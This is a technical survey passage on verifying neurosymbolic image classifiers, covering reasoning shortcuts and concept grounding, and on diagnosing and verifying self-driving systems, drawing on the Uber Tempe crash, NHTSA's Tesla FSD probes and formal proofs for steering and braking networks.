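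## Image classifiers with logical rules: proved robustness and wrong concepts

In the river models, a network compensated for a wrong formula. Image classifiers that combine a network with logical rules can have the opposite fault, where the rules are correct and the network misidentifies what is in the image, but the final answer is still right.

These classifiers, called neurosymbolic, work in two stages. A network assigns probabilities to concepts in the image, such as which digits it shows or whether there is a red light. Fixed rules then derive the answer, such as the sum of the digits or the decision to stop. Developers usually train the network only on the final answers, because labelling every concept in every image takes a lot of work.

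A standard verifier can check the neural network and the logical rules together, and the rules add little difficulty. But a robustness proof relies on the concepts the network learned, which can be wrong if the network was trained only on final answers.

### Turning rules into arithmetic

*A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) gives a driving example in which two networks take the same dashcam image as input. One estimates the probabilities of a red light and of a car in front. The other splits probability between accelerating and braking. The rules require the car to brake if there is a red light or a car in front, and to either accelerate or brake, but not both.

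A compiler turns the rules, once and in advance, into a circuit that only adds, subtracts and multiplies. Here the probability that the rules hold is

p = brake + accelerate × (1 − red) × (1 − car)

If the networks output 0.7 for brake, 0.3 for accelerate, 0.6 for a red light and 0.8 for a car, then p = 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.724. The specification requires p to stay above 0.5 for every image whose pixels differ from the original by at most ε.

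The circuit is ordinary arithmetic, so Manginas and colleagues attach it to the networks' outputs and save the combined system in ONNX, the usual file format for verifiers. The verifier auto_LiRPA then treats the system as one network. They use interval bound propagation, the simplest kind.

Suppose the permitted changes to an image let brake vary from 0.6 to 0.9, accelerate from 0.1 to 0.4, red from 0.3 to 0.4 and car from 0.1 to 0.2. Combining the extremes gives the probability a lower limit of 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.648 and an upper limit of 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 1.152. The upper limit is impossibly high because the calculation ignores that brake and accelerate add up to 1. The true range is 0.792 to 0.963. The proof still succeeds because the loose lower limit is above 0.5.

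The minimum and maximum of p can be calculated exactly. Because p changes linearly with each probability when the others are fixed, both occur where every probability is at its lower or upper limit. With n probabilities there are 2ⁿ such combinations, and Manginas and colleagues show that finding the minimum and maximum is NP-hard even after the rules have been converted into a circuit.

### Certified robustness on digits and driving

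Manginas and colleagues first tested a system that adds several handwritten digits. A small network trained on individually labelled digits classifies each digit with 98% accuracy, and the rules compute a probability for every possible sum. The table gives the share of test cases they certified with ε = 0.001. The second method uses intervals for the network and the exact solver Gurobi for the rules.

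| Digits added | Intervals for everything | Exact solver for the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.6% | 90.6% |
| 3 | 86.1% | 86.2% |
| 4 | 81.2% | 81.3% |
| 5 | 76.7% | 78.3% |

The decline comes almost entirely from the number of images. If the verifier can certify 95.2% of single digits, it should certify about 90.6% of pairs, 86.3% of triples, 82.1% of fours and 78.2% of fives, which is close to what the exact solver achieved. Intervals lost another 1.6 points with five digits because their looseness builds up through the larger circuit.

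The exact solver was far slower, although it could use up to 1,024 threads and the interval method used one. With ε = 0.01 and five or six digits, it did not verify any cases in 72 hours. Marabou, the exact verifier used for the satellite detector, could not process the whole system because it does not support some of the necessary operations. On the digit network alone, Marabou took an average of 314 seconds per image.

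The study shows that verifying the hybrid is only slightly harder than verifying the digit network alone. It doesn't compare the hybrid with an end-to-end network that reads all the digits and outputs their sum, so we can't conclude from it that the hybrid is easier to verify.

The second test applied the rules about red lights and braking to 3,143 frames from 22 dashcam videos. Each frame has 230,400 input values. The two networks have six layers each and were 97.2% and 96.3% accurate. Verification took 0.09 seconds per frame.

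| Largest change to a pixel (ε) | Frames certified |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.8% |
| 0.00005 | 92.7% |
| 0.0001 | 82.6% |
| 0.0005 | 6.2% |
| 0.001 | 0% |

These changes are tiny compared with the noise from any real camera. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, one brightness step in an ordinary image is about 0.004, forty times the largest change at which most frames passed. The results don't show whether the networks are fragile or the intervals are too loose. Manginas and colleagues expect certified training to allow much larger changes.

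The specification also has a gap, because it compares the two networks only with each other and not with the actual road scene. If the detector misses a red light and the other network accelerates, then red and car are near 0, accelerate is near 1, and p is close to 1, so the verifier could certify that frame. The only evidence that the detector recognizes red lights is its accuracy on labelled frames, and most neurosymbolic systems have no such labels for training.

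### Right answers from wrong concepts

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) describes the failure that can result, called a reasoning shortcut. The system gives accurate answers that follow the rules, but its concepts don't mean what their names suggest.

Take images of two digits, each 0 or 1, and the rule XOR, which gives 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they match. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 always gets the right answer. If somebody then reuses the network with the rule AND, which gives 1 only if both digits are 1, it fails on two of the four cases:

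| Digits shown | Digits read | XOR: correct / given | AND: correct / given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / **1** |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / **0** |

Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, trained a small network on this XOR task 20 times. All 20 trained networks gave the right answers, but 11 had swapped the digits. Nothing in training favours either reading of the digits, so both are about equally likely.

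In Marconato and colleagues' driving example, the rule is to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that classifies every pedestrian as a red light still stops whenever it should. If an autonomous ambulance reused that network with a rule that allows it to cross red lights in an emergency, it would drive on with pedestrians in the road.

The number of possible shortcuts depends on the rule and on how the network reads the image. If the network reads both XOR digits as a single picture, it can map each of the four digit pairs to either of the two pairs that have the same answer. This allows 2⁴ = 16 mappings that always give the right answer, but 15 of them misidentify digits. If the same network reads each digit separately, only the correct mapping and the one that swaps 0 and 1 remain.

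With three digits, swapping 0 and 1 no longer gives correct answers, because flipping all three digits changes the XOR. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) counts 65,536 mappings that give correct answers when the network reads the three bits together, but only one when it reads them separately.

### Concept accuracy on standard benchmarks

Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, measured how often standard neurosymbolic methods recognised the correct concepts after training only on answers:

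- In MNIST-EvenOdd, the network sees pairs of handwritten digits and learns from their sums. Four methods identified 3–13% of the digits correctly. Guessing would get about 10%.
- In Kand-Logic, it sees coloured shapes and learns whether they form a pattern. Three methods identified 35–39% of the shapes and colours, each of which has three options.
- In BDD-OIA, it sees real driving images and learns which actions are allowed. One method scored 0.08 for its concepts on the F1 scale, which counts both missed and false detections and gives a perfect system 1.

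On the first two benchmarks, the concepts were therefore about as good as guesses. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, conclude that learning good concepts is "far-from-solved" for both neurosymbolic and purely neural models. But each concept in a neurosymbolic system's rules has a name, and users are likely to believe that the concept matches it.

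### Why more data does not help

As with the river models, a larger training set can't reveal the error, because the correct and swapped XOR networks give the same answer on every image. Marconato and colleagues review a proof that even unlimited data can't reveal such errors whenever several sets of concepts lead to the same answer.

More data helps if it adds combinations that rule out a wrong reading. If one network reads each digit separately and learns from sums, training on 0 + 0 = 0 forces it to read 0 correctly, and training on 7 + 7 = 14 forces it to read 7 correctly. With all ten doubles, no shortcut remains. MNIST-EvenOdd allows shortcuts because it leaves out many pairs. In Andolfi and Giunchiglia's example, the dataset contains only the pairs (0, 6) and (2, 8), so a network could read them as (3, 3) and (5, 5) and get both sums right.

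Adding images without concept labels can make the learned concepts worse. Andolfi and Giunchiglia gave a standard model a small set of driving images with labelled concepts, then added increasing numbers of images with only the action labelled. The model's concept score fell substantially as they added more of these images, probably because the few images with labelled concepts had less influence on training.

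### Symmetries of the rules

Developers can check for shortcuts before training, from the rules alone. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) gives an example with four images that show the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3, one each. The rules say that the first and fourth digits add up to 3, and so do the second and third. Eight assignments of digits to images satisfy these rules, but only one is correct, and the other seven are shortcuts. Labelling the second image as 1 leaves the correct assignment and one shortcut.

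Takemura and colleagues provide one algorithm that finds such alternative assignments and another that adds constraints until only the intended assignment remains. Deciding whether a set of rules allows any shortcut is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

Many shortcuts come from symmetries, which are ways of relabelling concepts that turn every valid assignment into another valid one. For example, swapping 0 and 1 is a symmetry of XOR but not of AND. Takemura and colleagues' definition applies the same relabelling to every concept. This suits digits, but Xu (2026) notes in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* that it doesn't fit a scene where colour has two possible values and shape has three. On one such benchmark, symmetry appeared to leave 91% of the pairs of valid assignments unexplained when the shorter lists of values were padded with dummy values. When Xu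 gave each concept its own relabelling, symmetry explained every pair.

Xu also tested where trained models make errors, using arithmetic on handwritten digits and ten training runs per task. In 94 cases, a model misread the digits but gave the right answer. All 94 were multiplications with a product of zero, as the theory predicted. A model that reads 0 and 3 as 0 and 7, for example, still gets the product right. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 behaved like zero, these errors occurred with 7 instead.

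Most of these errors are probably ordinary misreadings that the rule hides. Xu calculated that random mistakes at these models' error rate would produce 6.2 such cases per run, compared with the 9.4 observed. The remaining third suggests that training on answers also causes some errors.

### What a proof about concepts is worth

A proof about a model's answers can hold even if the network has learned a shortcut. The rules guarantee that the answer fits the predicted concepts, whatever they are, much as clipping keeps the correction in range for any weights. A verifier could also certify that small changes to an image don't alter the XOR answer, and the swapped network might pass as easily as the correct one. But the certificate doesn't cover AND, so anyone who changes the rule has to verify the model again.

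Proofs stated in terms of the network's concepts are more dangerous. Suppose a manufacturer wants to prove that the ambulance always stops for pedestrians in the road. The specification can't be written in pixels, so it uses the network's pedestrian output. If the network reports every pedestrian as a red light, that output is never on, so the statement "whenever the pedestrian output is on, the ambulance stops" is true simply because the condition never arises. The verifier would correctly certify the statement, but the ambulance would still drive at pedestrians.

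Marconato and colleagues warn that this problem can affect any verification stated in terms of concepts, particularly if another party supplies the network that defines them. Checking the concepts against labelled images reduces the risk but does not prove that they are correct.

### Labelled examples and prototypes

The most direct remedy is to label some concepts. Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled 126 driving images and, in the two synthetic benchmarks, one image per concept. They pretrained an ordinary network on these images, adding slightly altered copies for the synthetic benchmarks. They also used the images to compute a prototype for each concept by averaging the network's internal representations of its labelled examples. The network then classifies a new image by its distance from each prototype, so it favours the concepts that the image resembles, even when the image has no concept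 labels.

| Benchmark | Answers only | Ordinary network, pretrained | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd, concept accuracy | 3–13% | 33–64% | 95–98% |
| Kand-Logic, concept accuracy | 35–39% | 90–92% | 91–94% |
| BDD-OIA, concept F1 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

The prototypes made a large difference on MNIST-EvenOdd but added little on Kand-Logic, where nearly all the improvement came from the labels. The improvement on real driving images is not convincing, since the score was still very low and varied by about 0.15 between runs.

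On Kand-Logic, the F1 score of one prototype method fell from 0.94 to 0.65 when one concept had no labelled examples, and to 0.42 when two concepts had none.

Labelling many examples of only a few concepts worked badly on its own. When Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled every 4 and every 9 in MNIST-EvenOdd, the F1 scores of three methods were between 0.01 and 0.22. Adding a loss term that encourages the network to use all the digits raised two of the scores to 0.96 and 0.98, but the third to only 0.31.

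*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) also uses one labelled image per concept, but its method doesn't need a new loss function for each task. The method stores a list of concept assignments that satisfy the rules and favours those closest to the prototypes. For a pair of digits that add up to 10, there are nine possible assignments, and the prototypes help pick the one that matches the images. Digit accuracy was 96% on MNIST-EvenOdd, compared with 27% for a method that searched valid assignments without prototypes. On small Sudoku boards labelled only as valid or invalid, it was 99%, compared with 32%.

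### Several tasks, and doubt about the concepts

Training on several rules that share the same concepts can remove shortcuts without any concept labels. In the two-digit example, a network that must get both XOR and AND right can't swap 0 and 1. A network that reads each digit separately must then read both correctly, but one that reads the pair as a single picture can still confuse 0, 1 with 1, 0, because both rules give the same answer for these pairs. A third rule that depended on the order of the digits would rule out this confusion. In practice, it is hard to find enough rules that tell the concepts apart, with labelled answers for each.

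If no such information is available, the system's probabilities can at least reflect its uncertainty. For a picture of two different digits under XOR, it should give 50% to (0, 1) and 50% to (1, 0). Van Krieken and colleagues prove that the usual design, which gives each digit its own independent probability, can almost never represent this kind of uncertainty. If each digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, all four pairs get 25%, so half the probability goes to pairs with the wrong answer. They replaced this design with a network that assigns a probability to each pair, and trained it to spread probability evenly over the pairs that fit the answer. It learned the right answers and the 50/50 split.

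Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2026), in *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, get a similar result from a single trained model by averaging its output over the symmetries of the rules. If a network assigns 100% probability to 1, 1, averaging with the swapped reading gives 50% to 1, 1 and 50% to 0, 0. The XOR answer is still 0 with certainty, but the AND answer is now 50/50. For 0, 1 and 1, 0, both readings give the correct AND answer, so it stays certain. The AND answer is therefore uncertain only for 0, 0 and 1, 1, the two cases that the swapped network gets wrong.

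In tests on handwritten digits, this averaging left the accuracy of the answers unchanged and gave better-calibrated probabilities for the concepts than an ensemble of networks trained to disagree. However, it also removes justified confidence from a network that happened to learn the right digits. The method covers only shortcuts that come from a symmetry, so Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf recommend an ensemble or a more expressive model for the rest.

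All these remedies assume that people supply the correct rules. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) study models that learn the rules as well as the concepts. In their example, a model learns whether the sum of two digits is odd, but no training pair has an even digit followed by an odd one. The model can reduce each digit to 0 for even and 1 for odd, then subtract the second from the first. This gives the right answer for every training pair: 1 for odd–even pairs and 0 for the others. But it gives −1 for every even–odd pair, where the right answer is 1. They found that the usual remedies often did not work for these models.

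## Self-driving cars: diagnosing a modular system and verifying an end-to-end one

In the neurosymbolic classifiers, correct rules could turn wrong concepts into right answers, but in a self-driving car the rules can make a wrong label fatal. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists what the software detected, predicted and planned in the seconds before the crash. Investigators could produce that list because the software was modular, with separate stages for recognising objects, predicting their paths and braking.

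### How the Uber car worked

The car, a modified Volvo, carried a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance), eight radars and eleven cameras. Its software worked in stages:

1. **Recognise.** It combined the sensor data to detect objects and labelled each one as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other".
2. **Track.** It stored each object's successive positions and calculated its speed and heading.
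3. **Predict.** It gave most objects a goal based on the label. It expected a vehicle or bicycle in a lane to follow that lane and treated an "other" object as stationary. A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no goal, but the software could project a path from the person's speed if the label stayed the same.
4. **Plan.** If a predicted path crossed the car's own, it changed speed or direction.

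Trained networks normally recognise objects, while the goals and braking limits look like hand-written rules. This division is an inference, because the NTSB describes what the software did, not how Uber coded it.

One of the rules discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed. Suppose an object is 6 m to the side of the car's path and, half a second later, 5 m. It is approaching at 2 m/s and will reach the path in 2.5 seconds. If the label changes at the second reading, the software has only one position, so it can't calculate a speed and may predict that the object will stay still.

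Another rule covered emergencies, defined as cases where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. The software then held off braking for one second, in case of a false alarm, and relied on the human operator to take over. If the danger remained, it braked hard only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually.

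### The last 5.6 seconds

The car was travelling at about 45 mph when its radar first detected the woman.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
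| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; the software holds back the brakes |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; the alert sounds and a gradual slowdown begins |

The software never labelled the woman a pedestrian. The operator, who had been streaming a video on a phone, looked up about a second before the impact and turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph.

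Within its own braking limits, the car needed about 42 m to stop from 45 mph, a distance it covers in 2.1 seconds at that speed. The software had therefore detected her 3.5 seconds before the car had to start braking to stop in time, and during that time it predicted that she would stand still or move along the next lane. By 1.2 seconds before impact she was about 22 m away, and stopping in that distance requires braking at 8.4 m/s² or more.

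The one-second delay probably mattered less than the wrong predictions. If the software had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, increasing deceleration at its permitted 5 m/s³, the car would still have hit the pedestrian at roughly 35 mph. With the 20 m/s³ limit that Uber adopted later, it would have hit her at about 23 mph.

### Faults where the parts met

Each wrong prediction in the logs can be traced to a rule. The software made the "stationary" predictions because it had discarded the object's earlier positions. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds it had some history to use, but its goals for vehicles and bicycles still led it to predict that the object would follow its lane. Uber changed both rules after the crash, so the software now keeps an object's positions when the label changes and can predict that a pedestrian will cross outside a crosswalk. Uber also removed the delay and allowed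 hard braking that would only make a collision less severe.

Another fault was in how Uber's software and Volvo's worked together. The car came with Volvo's emergency braking, but Uber switched it off during automated driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise competing commands. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements with its system switched on. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

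Uber reran the crash data on software from September 2018 and reported that it would have recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical file from the same investigation, notes that this version contained other changes. The rerun therefore can't show which change would have been enough. Part of the improvement came from better recognition.

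The logs are much less informative about the recogniser, because they record its labels but not why it switched between them. The NTSB attributes the missing "pedestrian" label to a design that made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. This explains the missing goal better than it explains why the software classified the pedestrian as a vehicle and then a bicycle.

The separate stages also didn't help anyone find these faults before the crash, although Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times and operators had occasionally encountered people crossing mid-block. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

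### Tesla's crashes in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) relies on cameras alone and requires a driver to supervise it. Tesla described version 12, which reached customers in early 2024, as an end-to-end network. In October 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation after four FSD crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian.

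By March 2026 the case covered nine crashes and about 3.2 million cars. NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026), which Electrek (2026) describes as the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD failed to detect the poor visibility or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

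The reason isn't in the records. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, so the agency suspects that some went unreported. Tesla also estimated that an update to its visibility detector might have affected three of the nine crashes.

In July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for the FSD version in each crashed car, the logs, the path FSD had planned, and how far FSD can detect objects in fog and glare. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to supply the details of each crash. So the public record before that date didn't establish how many of the cars were running an end-to-end version. The fatal crash happened in November 2023, before version 12 reached customers.

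### Is a modular system easier to diagnose?

The Tempe record is far more detailed than the Tesla one, but the designs of the two systems explain only part of the difference. Uber gave investigators a full playback from a single development car that recorded nearly everything. Tesla's case concerns customers' cars, and much of the evidence isn't public. Bloomberg Law's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month* (2025) reports that Tesla asked for its answers in a separate inquiry into its robotaxis to be kept confidential.

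An end-to-end system can also report intermediate results, such as the vehicles it detects or the path it plans. For an investigation into FSD running red lights and entering wrong lanes, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asks Tesla for a timeline of each incident, starting 30 seconds before the violation. The timeline must include how FSD classified signals and signs and what it planned to do, so it would look much like the Tempe table.

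But the two tables wouldn't be equally strong evidence of why the car acted as it did. In Uber's software, a rule turned the label "other" into the prediction "stationary". An end-to-end network might correctly show a red light on its display and still drive through it, because the part that produces the display can be separate from the part that controls the car. Investigators would have to test whether changing the part that produces the display also changes how the car drives.

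Repairs differ too. Uber could rewrite the rule that discarded positions. For Tesla's visibility detector, NHTSA asks how many examples of fog, glare and dust the training data contained and how often the detector was wrong. Adding examples and retraining may fix such a fault, but only new tests can show whether it did. The evidence therefore suggests that modular systems are easier to diagnose, mainly when the fault is in the rules. A fault inside a modular system's recogniser is about as hard to explain as one in an end-to-end network.

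### Proving limits on a steering network in fog

An end-to-end network is harder to specify and to diagnose because its input is an image. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) describes fog, night and low sun as sets of images small enough for a verifier to handle. The work uses the CARLA driving simulator and networks that turn a camera image directly into a steering angle while the car holds 20 mph.

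A robustness specification that lets every pixel change enough to turn day into night also covers countless images that no camera could produce. Ghalan and colleagues instead rendered the same view twice, once in clear conditions and once in fog, and blended the two:

x(s) = clear + s·(fog − clear), for s between 0 and 1

If a pixel has brightness 0.8 in the clear image and 0.4 in the foggy one, it is 0.6 at s = 0.5. The verifier then handles one unknown number instead of thousands. The method splits the range of s into 16 pieces and uses CROWN's linear bounds to find limits on the steering angle for each piece.

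They also needed a limit on how much the steering may change. The car has 0.668 m of room on each side of its lane. If a steering error Δ persists for T seconds, the car drifts sideways by about

v²T²Δ/(2L)

where v is the speed (8.94 m/s) and L is the distance between the axles (3.0 m). With T = 1.85 s, an error of 0.84 degrees uses up the whole 0.668 m. They chose T by observing when cars began to leave the lane on the simulated highway, and then reused it on the other road.

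The verifier bounds the steering change at points about 14 m apart along the road. The network passes if the average change over the whole road stays within the limit, even if the strength s differs at every point. The second road, an urban arterial, had 133 points. Testing ten strengths at each point would mean checking 10¹³³ combinations, whereas the proof took a few minutes on one graphics processor.

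### Ten agreements out of twelve

For each road, Ghalan and colleagues trained one network only in clear conditions and another in clear, foggy, night and low-sun conditions. The networks had between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLU neurons. The researchers then compared each certificate with simulated drives.

| Road and training | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | Stayed in lane, certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
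| Highway, all conditions | Stayed in lane, certified | Stayed in lane, certified | Stayed in lane, certified |
| Arterial, clear only | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
| Arterial, all conditions | Stayed in lane, **not certified** | Stayed in lane, **not certified** | Stayed in lane, certified |

No certified network left its lane. The researchers found actual patterns of varying strength that push the average over the limit, so the two disagreements aren't errors in the bounds. The drives used uniform fog, so they never tested such patterns.

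The agreement on the arterial is weaker than it looks. For the network trained only on clear conditions, the computed steering change peaked at an intermediate strength, reaching 1.01 times the limit at s = 0.41 for fog and 1.87 times the limit at s = 0.60 for low sun. Ghalan and colleagues say this explains why the car left its lane. But the drives used full-strength fog and low sun, where the computed changes were only 0.69 and 0.37 times the limit. The method would therefore have passed both drives, so it probably missed whatever caused the failures. Nobody has yet driven the car at the intermediate strengths.

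Averaging over the road is one possible reason, since a network that drifts left for half the road and right for the other half can have an average change of zero. The researchers also tried judging each network by its worst single image, but this rejected networks that drove well.

The certificate also measures only the change from the network's own steering in clear conditions. The arterial network was certified for low sun, although it drifted as far as 2.19 feet from the lane's centre, which is the whole margin. It was not certified for night, when it never drifted more than 1.00 foot.

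### What the image specification leaves out

The blended images may not look like thin fog. Ghalan and colleagues had tried a standard fog formula, which matched the simulator's images fairly well, but the network reacted to it far more strongly than to the simulator's own fog. They didn't run the same comparison for the intermediate blends. They also left out rain, because the simulator draws it partly at random.

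All the images come from fixed positions along the road, so the certificate doesn't cover the different angles a camera records once the car begins to drift. It also doesn't cover a person stepping into the road. Because the network only steers, even a perfect certificate would not have prevented the death in Tempe.

### A learned model of the camera

Verifying emergency braking requires knowing what the camera would see at every distance from an obstacle, and nobody can write a formula for that. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) supplied the images by training a world model, a network that learns to generate what an agent would observe. Their model takes the distance, the speed, and numbers that stand for lighting and weather, and produces a 32 × 32 pixel image.

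In each cycle, the learned world model generates an image in place of the camera, a perception network estimates the distance from that image, and a controller uses the estimate and the true speed to choose how hard to brake. Ordinary equations of motion then give the new distance and speed. The cycle repeats 20 times a second for up to 11.9 seconds.

Akinwande and colleagues divided the starting conditions, with distances up to 60 m from the obstacle and speeds up to 30 m/s, into 10,000 cells. For each cell, they tried either to prove that the car always stops in time or to find a case where it doesn't, but some cells remain undecided. They also tested their verifier on an older kind of image generator, a GAN that produces greyscale images.

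| Model of the camera | Verifier | Proved safe | Failure found | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, greyscale | Earlier method | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| GAN, greyscale | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| World model, colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The verifier found failures in 35% of the grid's cells, but most of them result from the car's braking limit rather than the controller. At its strongest braking, 7.93 m/s², the car needs 57 m to stop from 30 m/s, and it physically cannot stop in time from nearly a third of the starting conditions in the grid.

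Nearly all the undecided cells are ones the researchers hadn't yet analysed. They estimate that finishing would bring the total to about 3,600 GPU-hours. The colour result also uses a simpler perception network than the original benchmark. Given ten GPU-hours, the verifier proved 120 cells safe with the simpler network and 10 with the original, which estimates distance more than twice as accurately.

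These proofs hold for the images the world model generates. Its colour images scored 0.82 for structural similarity to unseen simulator images, where 1 means identical structure, while a GAN with 130 times as many parameters scored 0.49. No theorem bounds the difference between the world model's images and the simulator's, and the researchers haven't compared its images with a real camera's. As with the quadrotor's imitation network, extending the proofs beyond the generated images would require a bound on that difference.

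### Is a modular system easier to prove safe?

A modular design lets people write a specification without referring to pixels. For example, a specification for Uber's software could have required that whenever an object's positions approach the car's path at a steady speed, the object's predicted path must cross the car's, whatever the object's labels. A single change of label is a counterexample to that requirement, and it can be found without a neural network verifier. The proof for the highway controller, which receives exact positions and speeds, also depends on a boundary between modules.

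A proof of this kind assumes that the recogniser reports the right positions. The proof would have been useful in Tempe, because the software tracked the woman until the impact but mostly got her label wrong. It would not have helped where FSD never detected the vehicle ahead.

Proving the whole car safe requires accounting for the camera images in either design. The emergency braking system is modular, with a perception network that passes an estimated distance to a separate controller, but verifying it still required a model of the camera. Modular systems are therefore easier to prove things about from the recogniser's output onwards. Neither of the 2026 studies compares a modular car with an end-to-end one on the same task, so they don't show that the complete proof is easier for a modular car.
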